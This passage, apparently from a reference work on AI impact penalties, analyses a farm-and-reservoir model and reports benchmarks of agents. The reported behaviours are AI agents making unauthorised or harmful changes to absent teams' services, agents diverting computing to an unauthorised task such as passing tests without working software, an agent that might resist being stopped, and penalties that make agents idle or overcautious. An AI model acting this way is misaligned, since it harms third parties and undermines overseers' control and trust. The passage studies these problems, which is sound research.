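The agents described so far could consider the town only if a designer included it in their rewards or auxiliary goals, or in a list of other agents' goals. A language model learns from a large amount of text, much of it about ordinary costs of this kind, so it can answer correctly when asked whether a town needs its reservoir. It is still unclear whether an agent built on such a model acts on this knowledge when its task doesn't mention the town.

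*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a software version of this. Its benchmark, FavorBench, has ten artificial code repositories, each with five services. Two services belong to the agents, Alice and Bob, and three belong to absent teams that never act or send messages. Alice and Bob have separate tasks and no shared reward, and each earns 10 points for every hidden test they pass.

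Alice's task requires a change to a file that only Bob can edit. The instructions tell the agents to send such requests to a reviewer, but in ten of the 12 tasks in each run the reviewer doesn't respond. Bob can still make the change, though nobody tells him to. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. In half of these ten tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful change helps Alice and harms nobody. For example, the obvious change might raise a limit for every service, and the careful one might add a separate limit for Alice's. In these "trap" tasks, the tests visible to the agents still pass after the harmful change. Choudhury and colleagues counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's hidden tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them.

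Each of four models ran 50 times after a warm-up of harmless tasks and 50 times after a warm-up of traps. During the warm-up, the reviewer was available and rejected harmful requests.

| Model | Tasks with a favour (harmless / trap warm-up) | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks (harmless / trap warm-up) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% / 67.2% | 49.7% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% / 41.8% | 70.3% / 52.3% |
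| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% / 34.0% | 75.2% / 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 1.4% |

Overall, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 did fewer favours but almost always found the harmless version, without a penalty or a description of the harm to avoid. The other three models could read the same files but often made the obvious change instead. They did this less often after the reviewer had rejected similar changes, so at least some of the harm seems to come from not checking rather than being unable to find a better solution.

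One family of tasks involves a shared pool of capacity, similar to the reservoir problem. In one case, a pool could handle 1,200 messages a second, or 120 for each of the ten units allocated to its users. Bob raised the allocation of Alice's service from two units to six without adding capacity. That left about 86 messages a second per unit, so the absent users got less. In another run, he also raised the capacity to 1,680, which kept the rate at 120. He could do this because capacity was a number in a file, and Choudhury and colleagues note that the task doesn't show anyone supplying it.

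Every trap in FavorBench has a harmless solution of this sort, so the benchmark measures whether agents avoid needless harm. It doesn't show what they would do if every way of helping Alice took something from an absent team, as irrigation does when the town needs all the water. Choudhury and colleagues define such "conflicting" cases but didn't test them.

### What a penalty for harm changed

Choudhury and colleagues then tried a penalty, using only the GPT model and 20 runs of ten trap tasks each. They told the agents that both would lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, and showed them a running record of their losses. The share of trap favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and Alice's success rate fell by the same amount.

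Two other conditions had no penalty but told the agents after each task which of the absent teams' tests had failed and which edited files were responsible. One of them also identified the exact change that caused the failure. Converting the percentages into counts makes the four conditions easier to compare:

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
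| Penalty with a record of losses | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback on tests and files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback on the exact change | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so Bob evidently did more than refuse to help. In matched examples, he replaced a shared change with a separate setting or a narrower permission. He also sometimes became too cautious. In one task, he made a harmless change without the penalty, but with it he only endorsed the change and left it to the absent reviewer.

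Feedback alone reduced harm by about as much as the penalty did, and it didn't reduce favours. With one model and 20 runs per condition, the differences between the penalty and the two kinds of feedback are too small to rank them. The penalty also came with information about past harm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning that something broke.

The penalty differs from an impact penalty because it applied when tests failed, and somebody had to write those tests to describe what each absent team needs. Relative reachability and AUP are meant to work without a list of such needs. The penalty was also part of the instructions and not of the model's training, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent trained with an impact penalty would behave.

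Other changes to the set-up had larger effects. Favours stopped when the agents were told not to make changes that their own tasks didn't need. In a smaller test where the reviewer was always available, favours also stopped, and Alice's success rate was 93%, compared with 54% when the reviewer was available only during the warm-up.

### Benchmarks of unrequested actions

Other recent benchmarks measure side effects in everyday office and programming work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the agent's actions against that list. For example, a user might ask for a reply to a customer's email, and the agent might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

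Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked what the user meant. For example, a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" was ambiguous because there were two such emails. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change.

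According to its paper, the benchmark measures whether an action was permitted, not whether it caused harm. An unauthorised comment on a ticket counts against the agent even if everyone finds it helpful. An authorised action doesn't count against the agent, even if it has a high opportunity cost. For example, the user may ask the agent to move a meeting, and the new time may take the only room that another group could have used.

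*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures damage in 150 programming tasks. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run again without adding the same text twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which is then no longer available for anything else. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm that the benchmark checks for.

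Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by repeatedly adjusting each task until a weaker model completed it and caused harm, and they kept only the tasks where this happened, so the 37% does not estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary work. It does show that stronger models often make the same mistakes. The benchmark's examples of harm include deleted files, corrupted data and weakened access controls, which damage something or expose it to misuse. Tests for these harms would not detect an agent that occupied a shared server all afternoon.

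*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) looks more directly at consideration for others by recording how often agents pay attention to other people, adjust their roles or coordinate. All three become more common as difficulties accumulate, to varying degrees. The paper doesn't measure whether each response was appropriate, so an agent that mentioned the town and then drained the reservoir could still count as having paid attention to others.

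FavorBench, *Task Success Is Not Enough* and VeriHarm-Bench all record a side effect as either present or absent. This makes the results easy to check, but it leaves out the size of the loss, which an opportunity cost measures. An agent that took one unit of the town's water without permission would get the same mark as one that took ten.

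## How heavy should the penalty be, and can one weight fit every resource?

An impact penalty can grow with the amount an agent uses, like a tax and unlike a pass-or-fail benchmark. Suppose the reservoir agent loses λ points of reward for each unit of water it pumps. It then pumps 10 − λ units, so it stops at the best level, 4 units, only if the weight λ is 6, the value of each unit to the town.

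Let $v$ be the town's value for a unit. If λ is lower than $v$, the agent pumps $v - \lambda$ units too many. The first of these costs the town hardly more than it adds to the wheat, and the last costs the town nearly $v - \lambda$ more than it adds. The average net loss per unit is half of that, so the total is

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - v)^2$$

The same formula applies to weights that are too high, up to 10, the weight at which the agent stops pumping. With no penalty, the loss is half of 6², or 18, as in the original calculation. The loss excludes the penalty points because they exist only in the agent's reward.

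Since the error is squared, a weight of 4 leaves a loss of only 2. If water is the only unlisted resource, any weight is better than none, because even a weight so heavy that the agent never pumps leaves a loss of 8.

### Two resources and one weight

A single weight does much worse when it has to cover resources with different values. In an example invented for this reference, the farm can also take free compost from a heap in the town. Compost raises the yield by the same curve as water, independently of how much water the agent uses, but a unit left on the heap is worth only 1 to the town's gardeners. The best plan is to take 4 units of water and 9 of compost. A penalty of λ per unit of either makes the agent take 10 − λ of each, and the two losses add up:

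$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - 6)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - 1)^2$$

| Weight | Units taken of each | Loss on water | Loss on compost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 18 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 40.5 | 48.5 |

The best single weight is 3.5, the average of the two true values. The agent then takes 2.5 units too much water and 2.5 units too little compost, leaving a loss of 6.25 that no other single weight can reduce. The weight that is exactly right for water leaves twice that loss. Weights above 7 lead to a greater loss than having no penalty, and at 10 the agent does nothing and the loss is 48.5.

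The problem also arises with a single resource if its value changes over time. Suppose a unit of water is worth 9 to the town in a drought and nothing when the reservoir is overflowing. The best fixed weight for one season of each kind is 4.5, which leaves a loss of 20.25 over the two seasons. That is half of what the loss would be with no penalty, but a weight that changed with the season could avoid the loss altogether.

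### When the penalty counts lost options

Relative reachability and AUP count lost options instead of units, so one weight can penalize the use of different resources differently. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example that painting some cars pink has a low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high one because little else would then be possible. The penalty for one more pink car therefore depends on what options remain.

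The proportion between these implicit penalties per unit is what matters for the farm, and here it should be 6 to 1. Suppose we use relative reachability without discounting, and neither the reservoir nor the heap ever refills. If each holds 12 units, using the first unit of either one makes a thirteenth of all combinations of levels unreachable. The penalties are therefore equal, as in the table above, at least for the first unit.

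If the heap holds 77 units instead, the first unit of compost rules out only 1/78 of the combinations, and the penalties for water and compost are in exactly the right proportion. With a weight of 78, the penalty would be 6 for the first unit of water and 1 for the first unit of compost. This match is not entirely luck, because plentiful things are often worth less per unit.

The penalties don't stay right, however, because each combination can be lost only once, so using up one resource lowers the penalty for using the other. After the agent has pumped 4 units of water, 9 of the 13 water levels are still within reach, and the penalty for using compost has fallen from 1 to about 0.69. If the agent emptied the reservoir, that penalty would fall to about 0.08. An agent that has already done a lot of damage therefore has less reason to avoid doing more.

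With random goals, AUP's price for water rises as the reservoir empties. But the designer still has only one weight, which raises or lowers all the prices together. The proportions come from the measure. The table gives the smallest loss that any weight can achieve on the two-resource farm if the measure charges constant prices in various proportions:

| Price of water to price of compost | Smallest possible loss |
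|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 0 |
| Compost is free | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 6.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 16.6 |
| Water is free | 18 |

A measure can overlook the less valuable resource with little harm, but if it overlooks the valuable one it is nearly useless at every weight, since the loss without any penalty is only 18.5. The measure therefore deserves more attention than the weight if a designer has time to improve only one.

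### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

The obvious way to set the weight is to start with one so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein didn't think this was especially safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI sat idle, and the next step might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues added that other common tuning procedures can also skip the safe range.

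Smaller steps help only if some range of weights is safe. Suppose every unit of water adds 10 to the yield, and the town must keep 8 of the 12 units. The agent pumps all 12 units if the weight is below 10 and none if it is above 10, so no weight reliably makes it stop at the 4 units the town can spare.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this can happen in a smooth problem too. Their example minimizes $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty on $\sin x$, every weight below 1 gives a solution that exceeds the limit, and every weight above 1 gives the opposite extreme, far below it. A weight equal to the limit's multiplier also fails. In convex problems, such as the original reservoir with its single-peaked yield, the right weight does give the right answer, but deep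 learning problems are rarely convex.

Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry was that any visible action by the AI could count as a large impact. People might report and discuss the mere fact that it had acted, which could affect economic policy or the development of AI. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact, so there would be no safe weight.

Turner and colleagues were more optimistic in 2019. In their gridworld with the crate, side effects appeared only at small weights, and they wrote that a designer could "seemingly" lower the weight until the agent was effective. But the designer of a gridworld can see every side effect. The farm's owner sees mainly the harvest, which grows each time he lowers the weight, and he can't tell from it when the weight has dropped below 3.5.

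One way to stop in time is to decide in advance how much of the task reward the agent should keep, as Krakovna and colleagues did in 2020. On the two-resource farm, keeping the full reward would rule out a penalty, because any positive weight reduces the amount of wheat. Keeping 90% gives a weight of about 3.16 and a loss of about 6.4, very close to the best possible. But the rule doesn't depend on the effects on the town, so it would give the same weight if water were worth 60 a unit.

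Tuning the weight can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven training runs, even with a search that halved the remaining range each time. In another task, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none put the average at 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest overshot, raising it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

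They say the difficulty arises because a weight sets an exchange rate between two quantities, often in different units, rather than the level the designer wants. A weight that works for one task may therefore fail on another. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight in response to observed losses instead of fixing it. A farm could do this only if somebody measured the town's losses.

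Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty is often the more natural choice when people want to discourage something but have no clear threshold for it. Impact in general seems to fit that description, since nobody knows how much impact a farm ought to have. A minimum supply of drinking water, however, is a clear threshold. If a penalty is used to protect it and the owner lowers the weight from 6 to 3, the town loses some protection, but the change looks like routine tuning and breaks no stated promise.

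### Scaling terms and impact budgets

AUP divides its penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after a no-op, which gives the weight $\lambda$ some meaning before any tuning. Turner and colleagues found that, with this scaling, the agent never finished its task if $\lambda$ was above 1. Finishing meant reaching the goal square, which ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. The unscaled penalty then equalled the scaling term, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

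This gave them an upper limit for the weight that held whichever random goals they drew, as long as the task reward was 1. If a designer multiplies the task reward by ten, they also have to multiply the weight by ten to get the same behaviour.

Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action. The weight is then the amount of reward the agent gives up for impact equal to that action's, which is easier to think about than a bare number. On the farm, the mild action might be filling one watering can. Either scaling term divides the penalties for water and compost by the same number, so it can't correct their proportions.

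A budget limits the total impact instead of penalizing each unit, but the agent still divides that total according to what helps its objective. Suppose the farm agent may take 13 units of water and compost combined, the same total as in the best plan, which takes 4 units of water and 9 of compost. Both resources raise the wheat yield in the same way, so the agent takes 6.5 units of each. It did the same with a weight of 3.5, and the loss is again 6.25.

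A budget does have an advantage where a small change in the weight would make the agent's behaviour jump. If every unit of water adds 10 to the yield, a budget of 4 units makes the agent pump 4, which no weight could reliably do. Raising the budget in small steps would then raise water use in small steps. The steps must still be small in absolute terms, because repeatedly doubling even a tiny budget soon produces large jumps. Turner's paperclip-sized unit is meant to keep the steps small.

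### The opportunity cost of doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein remark that people want a low negative impact, not a low impact overall, but can't define the negative impacts in advance. A penalty on all impact therefore also discourages good effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. It should obviously do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to.

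So inaction also forgoes benefits that the resources could have provided. On the two-resource farm, the idle agent at a weight of 10 wastes 48.5, more than two and a half times the loss from an agent with no penalty. Most of the waste is compost that would have done far more good on the field than on the heap. The idle agent still receives no penalty, because its measured impact is zero.

An impact penalty can cause a much greater loss than a harvest. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact. They propose using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim the laser and considers only worlds where the other AI is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying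 one has little impact. When both AIs are on, the laser has both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

This arrangement lets one large effect through and still penalises others, but people must know in advance which effect they want. Nobody could have set it up for the carbon dioxide, which was useful because nobody had expected it. The arrangement also fails if the two AIs can observe each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on.

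### Whether a cautious first plan can be revised

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that too much caution at the start is a temporary mistake. In 2019, Turner and colleagues described agent design as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it before the agent acts again. The aim is to do well over all the rounds. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, it wastes a little time and its designers can correct the reward function. If it breaks expensive equipment, that correction doesn't repair the equipment.

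The reply is strong only when overuse does lasting damage. If the reservoir and the heap refill every winter, a first season without a penalty loses 18.5, while a first season of idleness loses 48.5. The owner can correct either mistake in the spring, so starting cautiously only increases the loss.

Now suppose that pumping more than 9 units lets salt into the reservoir and permanently ruins it. The town then loses the 8 units it should have had, worth 48, in every later season. The cautious start loses 30 more than the bold one in the first season and makes up the difference in the second. An owner who doesn't know whether the damage would last has good reason to start cautiously, but not necessarily with a weight so high that the agent does nothing. A weight of 3.5 already keeps pumping well below 9 units.

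The owner also learns little from an idle agent. He can tell that the weight is too high, but not whether the town needs the water more than the compost. Waiting can also cause permanent losses, as it would with the asteroid.

In 2022 Turner and colleagues gave the reply a mathematical form, using their model in which a person reveals the true objective at some unknown time. If the chance of this is $p$ at each step, one formula for the best behaviour contains a penalty for falling below what a baseline policy could achieve, with the weight

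$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight is 1 if the chance $p$ is one half and about 0.11 if it is one in ten. A designer who knows only the average waiting time can set $p$ to one divided by that time. If the owner expects to revise the objective after ten steps, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is again about 0.11.

The penalty should be heavier when the correction is expected early, because the agent will soon need the options it has kept. As the expected wait for the correction grows without limit, the weight falls to zero, and the agent does best by pursuing the average of the possible objectives.

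This derivation replaces a guess about the weight with an estimate of when people will step in, which an owner may have. It doesn't avoid the two-resource problem, because the relative penalties on water and compost now come from the list of possible objectives and their probabilities. The reply also holds only if somebody comes back to revise the plan. If the owner never reconsiders the first weight, the farm's caution and the waste it causes will be permanent.

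## Could prices, constraints or questions to people replace the penalty?

An impact penalty on the farm's water use works best when its weight equals the value of the water to the town. A price, a rule or an answer from a person could replace the penalty, but only if it makes the agent take that value into account, so that the agent has more reason to save water when other people need it more.

### Forgone profit

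In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements asks whether an opportunity cost can restrain an AI agent without a penalty. In the model, each firm gives an agent an amount $A$ of computing capacity. The agent uses some for the work the owner wants and diverts the rest, $b$, to a task the owner did not authorise, such as passing performance tests without delivering working software. The owner expects this but can't directly control how the agent divides the capacity.

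The agent maximises

$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, and $m$ is the share of it that the agent expects people to keep. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. $\psi$ sets how much the agent values that score, and $b_0$ sets how quickly the gain from further diversion shrinks. If the agent diverts any capacity, it stops at the point where

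$$m\,\Pi'(A-b) = \frac{\psi}{b_0+b}$$

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, which is an opportunity cost. The agent counts this cost because its objective includes profit. If $\psi$ is small enough, the agent diverts nothing, even though its objective differs from the owner's.

Market prices further restrain diversion. When all agents divert more, firms have less useful computing and want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls, and each remaining unit of useful computing earns more profit.

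Shared risk weakens the restraint. Higher total diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. This loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. As the risk grows, $m$ falls, and forgone profit matters less to each agent. Each agent is also too small to affect the total, so it ignores its own contribution to the risk.

In Pinter's illustration, where the shared loss destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle at three levels of diversion. Putting the illustration's values into the condition above gives:

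| Capacity diverted | Profit from one more useful unit | Expected share kept | Expected profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 0.205 | 86% | 0.177 |
| About 35% | 0.282 | 18% | 0.051 |
| About 87% | 1.02 | 2.3% | 0.023 |

In the last row, useful computing is so scarce that another unit earns five times as much as it does in the first row. The agents still divert most of their capacity because they expect people to keep almost none of the profit.

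So the agent takes into account what computing is worth to its own firm but not what other firms lose, and the prospect of those losses makes it divert more. On the farm, counting forgone profit would protect the water the farm needs for a second planting, but not the town's water.

A government could add a charge on computing capacity. In Pinter's one-sector economy, firms install more capacity than is best for people. In the numerical example, they install 1 unit when the best amount is about 0.86. In an example with two sectors, a small charge on the first sector raises welfare, but the same charge on the second lowers it, because expanding the second sector makes the first sector's product scarcer and draws the first sector's agent back to useful work. Charging both sectors at the same rate still helps, but by about a quarter less than charging the first alone. A single rate is a compromise,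 as a single penalty weight was for water and compost. The owner pays the charge when the firm installs the capacity, so it doesn't directly affect how the agent then uses it.

Pinter's parameter values came from four language models, each asked three times to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms, and not from measurements of how much real agents divert. The language models' central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the probability of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But the low diversion is largely an input, since most of the answers stated how much agents would divert without shared risk. In two of the 36 scenarios the language models also supplied, the probability of a shared loss was about 68% and 83%. These figures make the assumptions in Pinter's model easier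 to inspect, but they aren't evidence that markets restrain AI agents.

### Tolls on actions with outside effects

An insurer could charge the agent for each risky action instead of relying on the agent's interest in profit. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets the toll for an action $a$ at

$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_0)$$

where $L_a$ is the uncertain loss that follows the action, $L_0$ is the loss that follows a safe default, and $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. The default keeps the purpose of the action but commits the agent to less. For sending an email, it is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for someone to approve. An action that lowers the risk costs nothing but earns no subsidy.

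To keep an agent from lowering its toll by splitting a large action into small ones, the proposal bases the toll on the running total within a boundary, such as one company over one month. Suppose the toll for pumping a total of $E$ units is $E^2$. The toll for pumping four units at once is 16. Pumping them one at a time adds tolls of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which also total 16. If the agent could open a new account for each unit, the total would be only 4, so the protection depends on how the contract defines the boundary.

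The agent also has a budget for tolls. Before each action, the system calculates a cautious upper estimate of the toll and lets the agent proceed only if the budget covers it. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. If there is at least a 95% chance that no toll exceeds its estimate, there is at least a 95% chance that the actual tolls stay within the budget. This guarantee covers the tolls but not people's welfare. An agent with no safer way to do its job may refuse to do it, and a toll can also push an agent towards behaviour that is worse in some other respect.

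The toll could make the agent take the town's loss into account if the contract covered the reservoir and someone could estimate the damage. But it applies only to changes in things that the contract designates, such as ledgers, databases and security permissions, so changes to an unlisted reservoir would incur no toll. The proposal also exempts changes that the agent alone can reverse freely and at once. An agent that locked the town out of the pump and kept the key could therefore incur no toll, since it could unlock the gate at any time.

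The agent's internal reasoning and token production are also exempt from the toll. That makes sense for insurance, because thinking by itself doesn't damage anyone's property. But thinking uses computing capacity, the resource whose opportunity cost Pinter studies. An agent that reasoned all afternoon on a shared server would pay no toll for preventing other people from running their work there.

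### Rules and lists of permitted changes

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) presents a planner for agents that have to follow written rules but may sometimes need to break one, for example during a rescue. Breaking a prohibition or neglecting a duty can carry a penalty, and the planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal with the least serious violations.

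Tummala and Inclezan give the example of a self-driving car with penalties from 1 to 3 points and three possible routes to the same place. One goes past pedestrians without stopping for them. Another enters a road marked "Do not enter" and then reaches 65 mph where the limit is 45. The last uses the same forbidden road but keeps to the limit. An earlier planner ranked such plans only by their number of steps, so it rated all three equally. With the penalties, the speeding route gets 6 points and the slower version gets 3, so the planner ranks the slower version higher. Tummala and Inclezan report that the penalties led to better plans in two test domains.

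Driving past the pedestrians also carries a 3-point penalty, or 6 points if the car runs a red light on the way. On this scale, endangering people can carry the same penalty as entering the wrong road. Tummala and Inclezan chose the scale only as an illustration and refine the pedestrian rule later in their paper. In practice, they would leave the numbers to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

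Rough numbers from an expert could still help the farm. Water is worth six times as much as compost to the town, while a scale from 1 to 3 allows a ratio of at most three to one. Prices at that ratio, 5.7 per unit of water and 1.9 per unit of compost, would give a total loss of 0.45, compared with 6.25 for the best single weight. An imprecise expert is therefore good enough, provided they know that both resources have other uses.

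Actions the rules don't mention are a harder problem. Tummala and Inclezan call an action "underspecified" if the rules neither permit nor prohibit it. Pumping from an unlisted reservoir is underspecified, so it has no penalty. In one behaviour mode from earlier work on the planner, the agent picks the shortest plan that breaks no rule and uses explicit permission only to choose between plans of equal length. That agent would pump the water if doing so saved a step.

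A list of permitted changes reverses this default, because the agent may change only what is on the list. If the owner lists only the soil, the wheat and the money, the agent leaves the reservoir alone, and the total value to the farm and the town stays at 72. If he adds the waterline, the agent pumps ten units and the total falls to 62. Neither list produces the best total of 80, because neither specifies how much the water is worth.

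Lists of prohibited changes and lists of permitted changes both depend on what their author foresaw. A prohibition can't cover a harm that nobody thought of, and a permission can allow one by accident, for example if the owner permits irrigation from a reservoir and the town later connects its water supply to it. A list of permitted changes also blocks benefits that nobody expected, such as a free way of removing carbon dioxide from the air.

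### Asking which features may change

An agent can ask the user about changes that a list of constraints doesn't cover. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) studied such an agent in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. It knows it may change some features of its surroundings but is unsure about others, which it treats as forbidden until the user permits a change. Since people won't answer endless questions, it asks about a limited number of features and chooses them to minimise its worst-case regret, the most reward it could miss by asking about the wrong ones.

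Zhang, Durfee and Singh proved that their method finds the best set of questions by this standard. In experiments, it was much faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best known shortcut. The method assumes that the agent has a list of the features, can predict which ones its plans will change, and can get a correct answer about each.

On the farm, the agent would ask its user before it touched the reservoir, which is clearly better than treating the water as free. But if the user said yes, the reservoir would lose all protection, and the agent would again pump ten units. The user also may not know or care about the town. For the agent to take the water's value into account, it would have to ask how much the water is worth, and someone who speaks for the town would have to answer.

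### Changing the objective as the agent works

People can also revise the agent's objective while it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of incomplete objectives so that a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the agent a new proxy objective or switches it off.

This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which in Proposition 3 might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. People can guarantee that they lose nothing only by switching the agent off immediately, so the best guaranteed gain is zero.

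Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, taking from an unmentioned attribute only when this helps it raise the proxy. By Theorem 3, the person should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a little more of the shared resource adds the most utility. Any resource the agent moves then goes from a less valuable use to a more valuable one, so near the starting state, raising the proxy also raises true utility.

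That guarantee is local, because sensitivities change as the agent works. Proposition 4 extends it to a sequence of steps if the agent doesn't move too far before the person next checks on it. On the farm, the first few units of water are worth more to the wheat than to the town, so wheat is a good proxy at first. An owner who stops the agent at four units gets the best total, 80. If he checks only after every three units, he lets the agent continue at three and stops it at six, for a total of 78. If he first checks after ten, the total has fallen to 62. The owner must also be able to change the objective or stop the pump, and an agent whose objective favors more pumping might resist him.

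Steps like these don't always lead to the best state. In an example made up for this reference, the content platform starts with ad revenue, engagement and diversity at 1 each and well-being at about 9.85. The proxy can include two attributes, but three are tied for the highest sensitivity, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee. Even so, moving some attention away from well-being would clearly help.

Proposition 5 solves this by combining the revisions with a strict limit on impact. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and the lowest sensitivity, and the agent must hold everything else constant. Under the model's assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. The platform gets there in three steps:

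| Attributes in the proxy | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| Ad revenue and well-being | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Engagement and well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Ad revenue and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The agent compares only two uses at a time, and the person makes sure they are the two where a transfer helps most. By the end, the agent has taken the value of every use into account.

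Neth replies that people need a proxy because they lack the measurements this method requires. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some step, so people must be able to measure every attribute. They must also measure true utility to calculate a sensitivity.

This is a strong objection to using Proposition 5 in practice. It applies fully to a resource nobody has thought of, but has less force for one that people know about but can't value exactly. In the reservoir example, any assigned value between 2 and 6 gave a better result than having no agent, so a rough answer from the town would be enough.

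Neth considers a weaker method that needs less information, because people have to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. They let the agent pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. The method doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement on the starting state, since things may get worse immediately. It can also be hard to tell whether utility is rising or falling. The owner will stop the pump too late if the town doesn't notice the shortage until August, and he may stop it when the agent was doing some good if a drought lowers the reservoir.

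### Inferring what people left out

Some methods try to learn the missing values without asking people. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer probably wrote an objective that led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so the agent considers many possible true objectives and gives more weight to those under which the written one would have worked well in those situations.

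For example, suppose a unit of water might be worth 0 or 6 to other people in a drought, and the agent initially thinks both are equally likely. The owner wrote his instructions in a wet spring, when the reservoir was overflowing and nobody else needed the water. An objective that mentioned only wheat would have worked well then in either case, so the agent learns nothing from the omission about the water's value in a drought. When a drought comes and both values are still possible, the agent pumps seven units if it uses the average of 3, or four if it plans for the worse case of 6.

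If the owner had written the same instructions during a drought, the agent would instead take the omission as evidence that the water was worth little, because an objective that ignored valuable water would have worked badly then. That inference is reasonable if the owner thought about the town, but wrong if he forgot it or didn't care.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where the designer had specified rewards for a few kinds of terrain but had not considered lava. An agent that followed the written reward often crossed lava on the way to the goal, while an agent that used their method and planned cautiously tended to avoid it. For this to work, the agent must know which situations the designer had in mind and be able to detect what is new. It can be cautious about something new without measuring its value, but it can't do more than that without further information.

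*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of evidence, the state of the environment when the agent arrives. People have usually been acting there already, so that state reflects some of what they want. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably taken care to walk around it. The agent considers how people with different preferences might have acted and favours the preferences that make the present state likely. In small test environments, the agent learned in this way to avoid breaking a vase that its stated reward didn't mention.

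The agent needs a model of how people's actions change the world, an estimate of how long they have been acting, and a description of the state that includes the relevant features. These requirements are easier to meet for a vase than for a reservoir, whose level depends on the rain as well as on people's choices. The agent might also infer from a full reservoir that people like it full, when the town is saving the water to use in August. It would then try to keep anyone, including the town, from drawing the water down.

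### Combining the methods with a penalty

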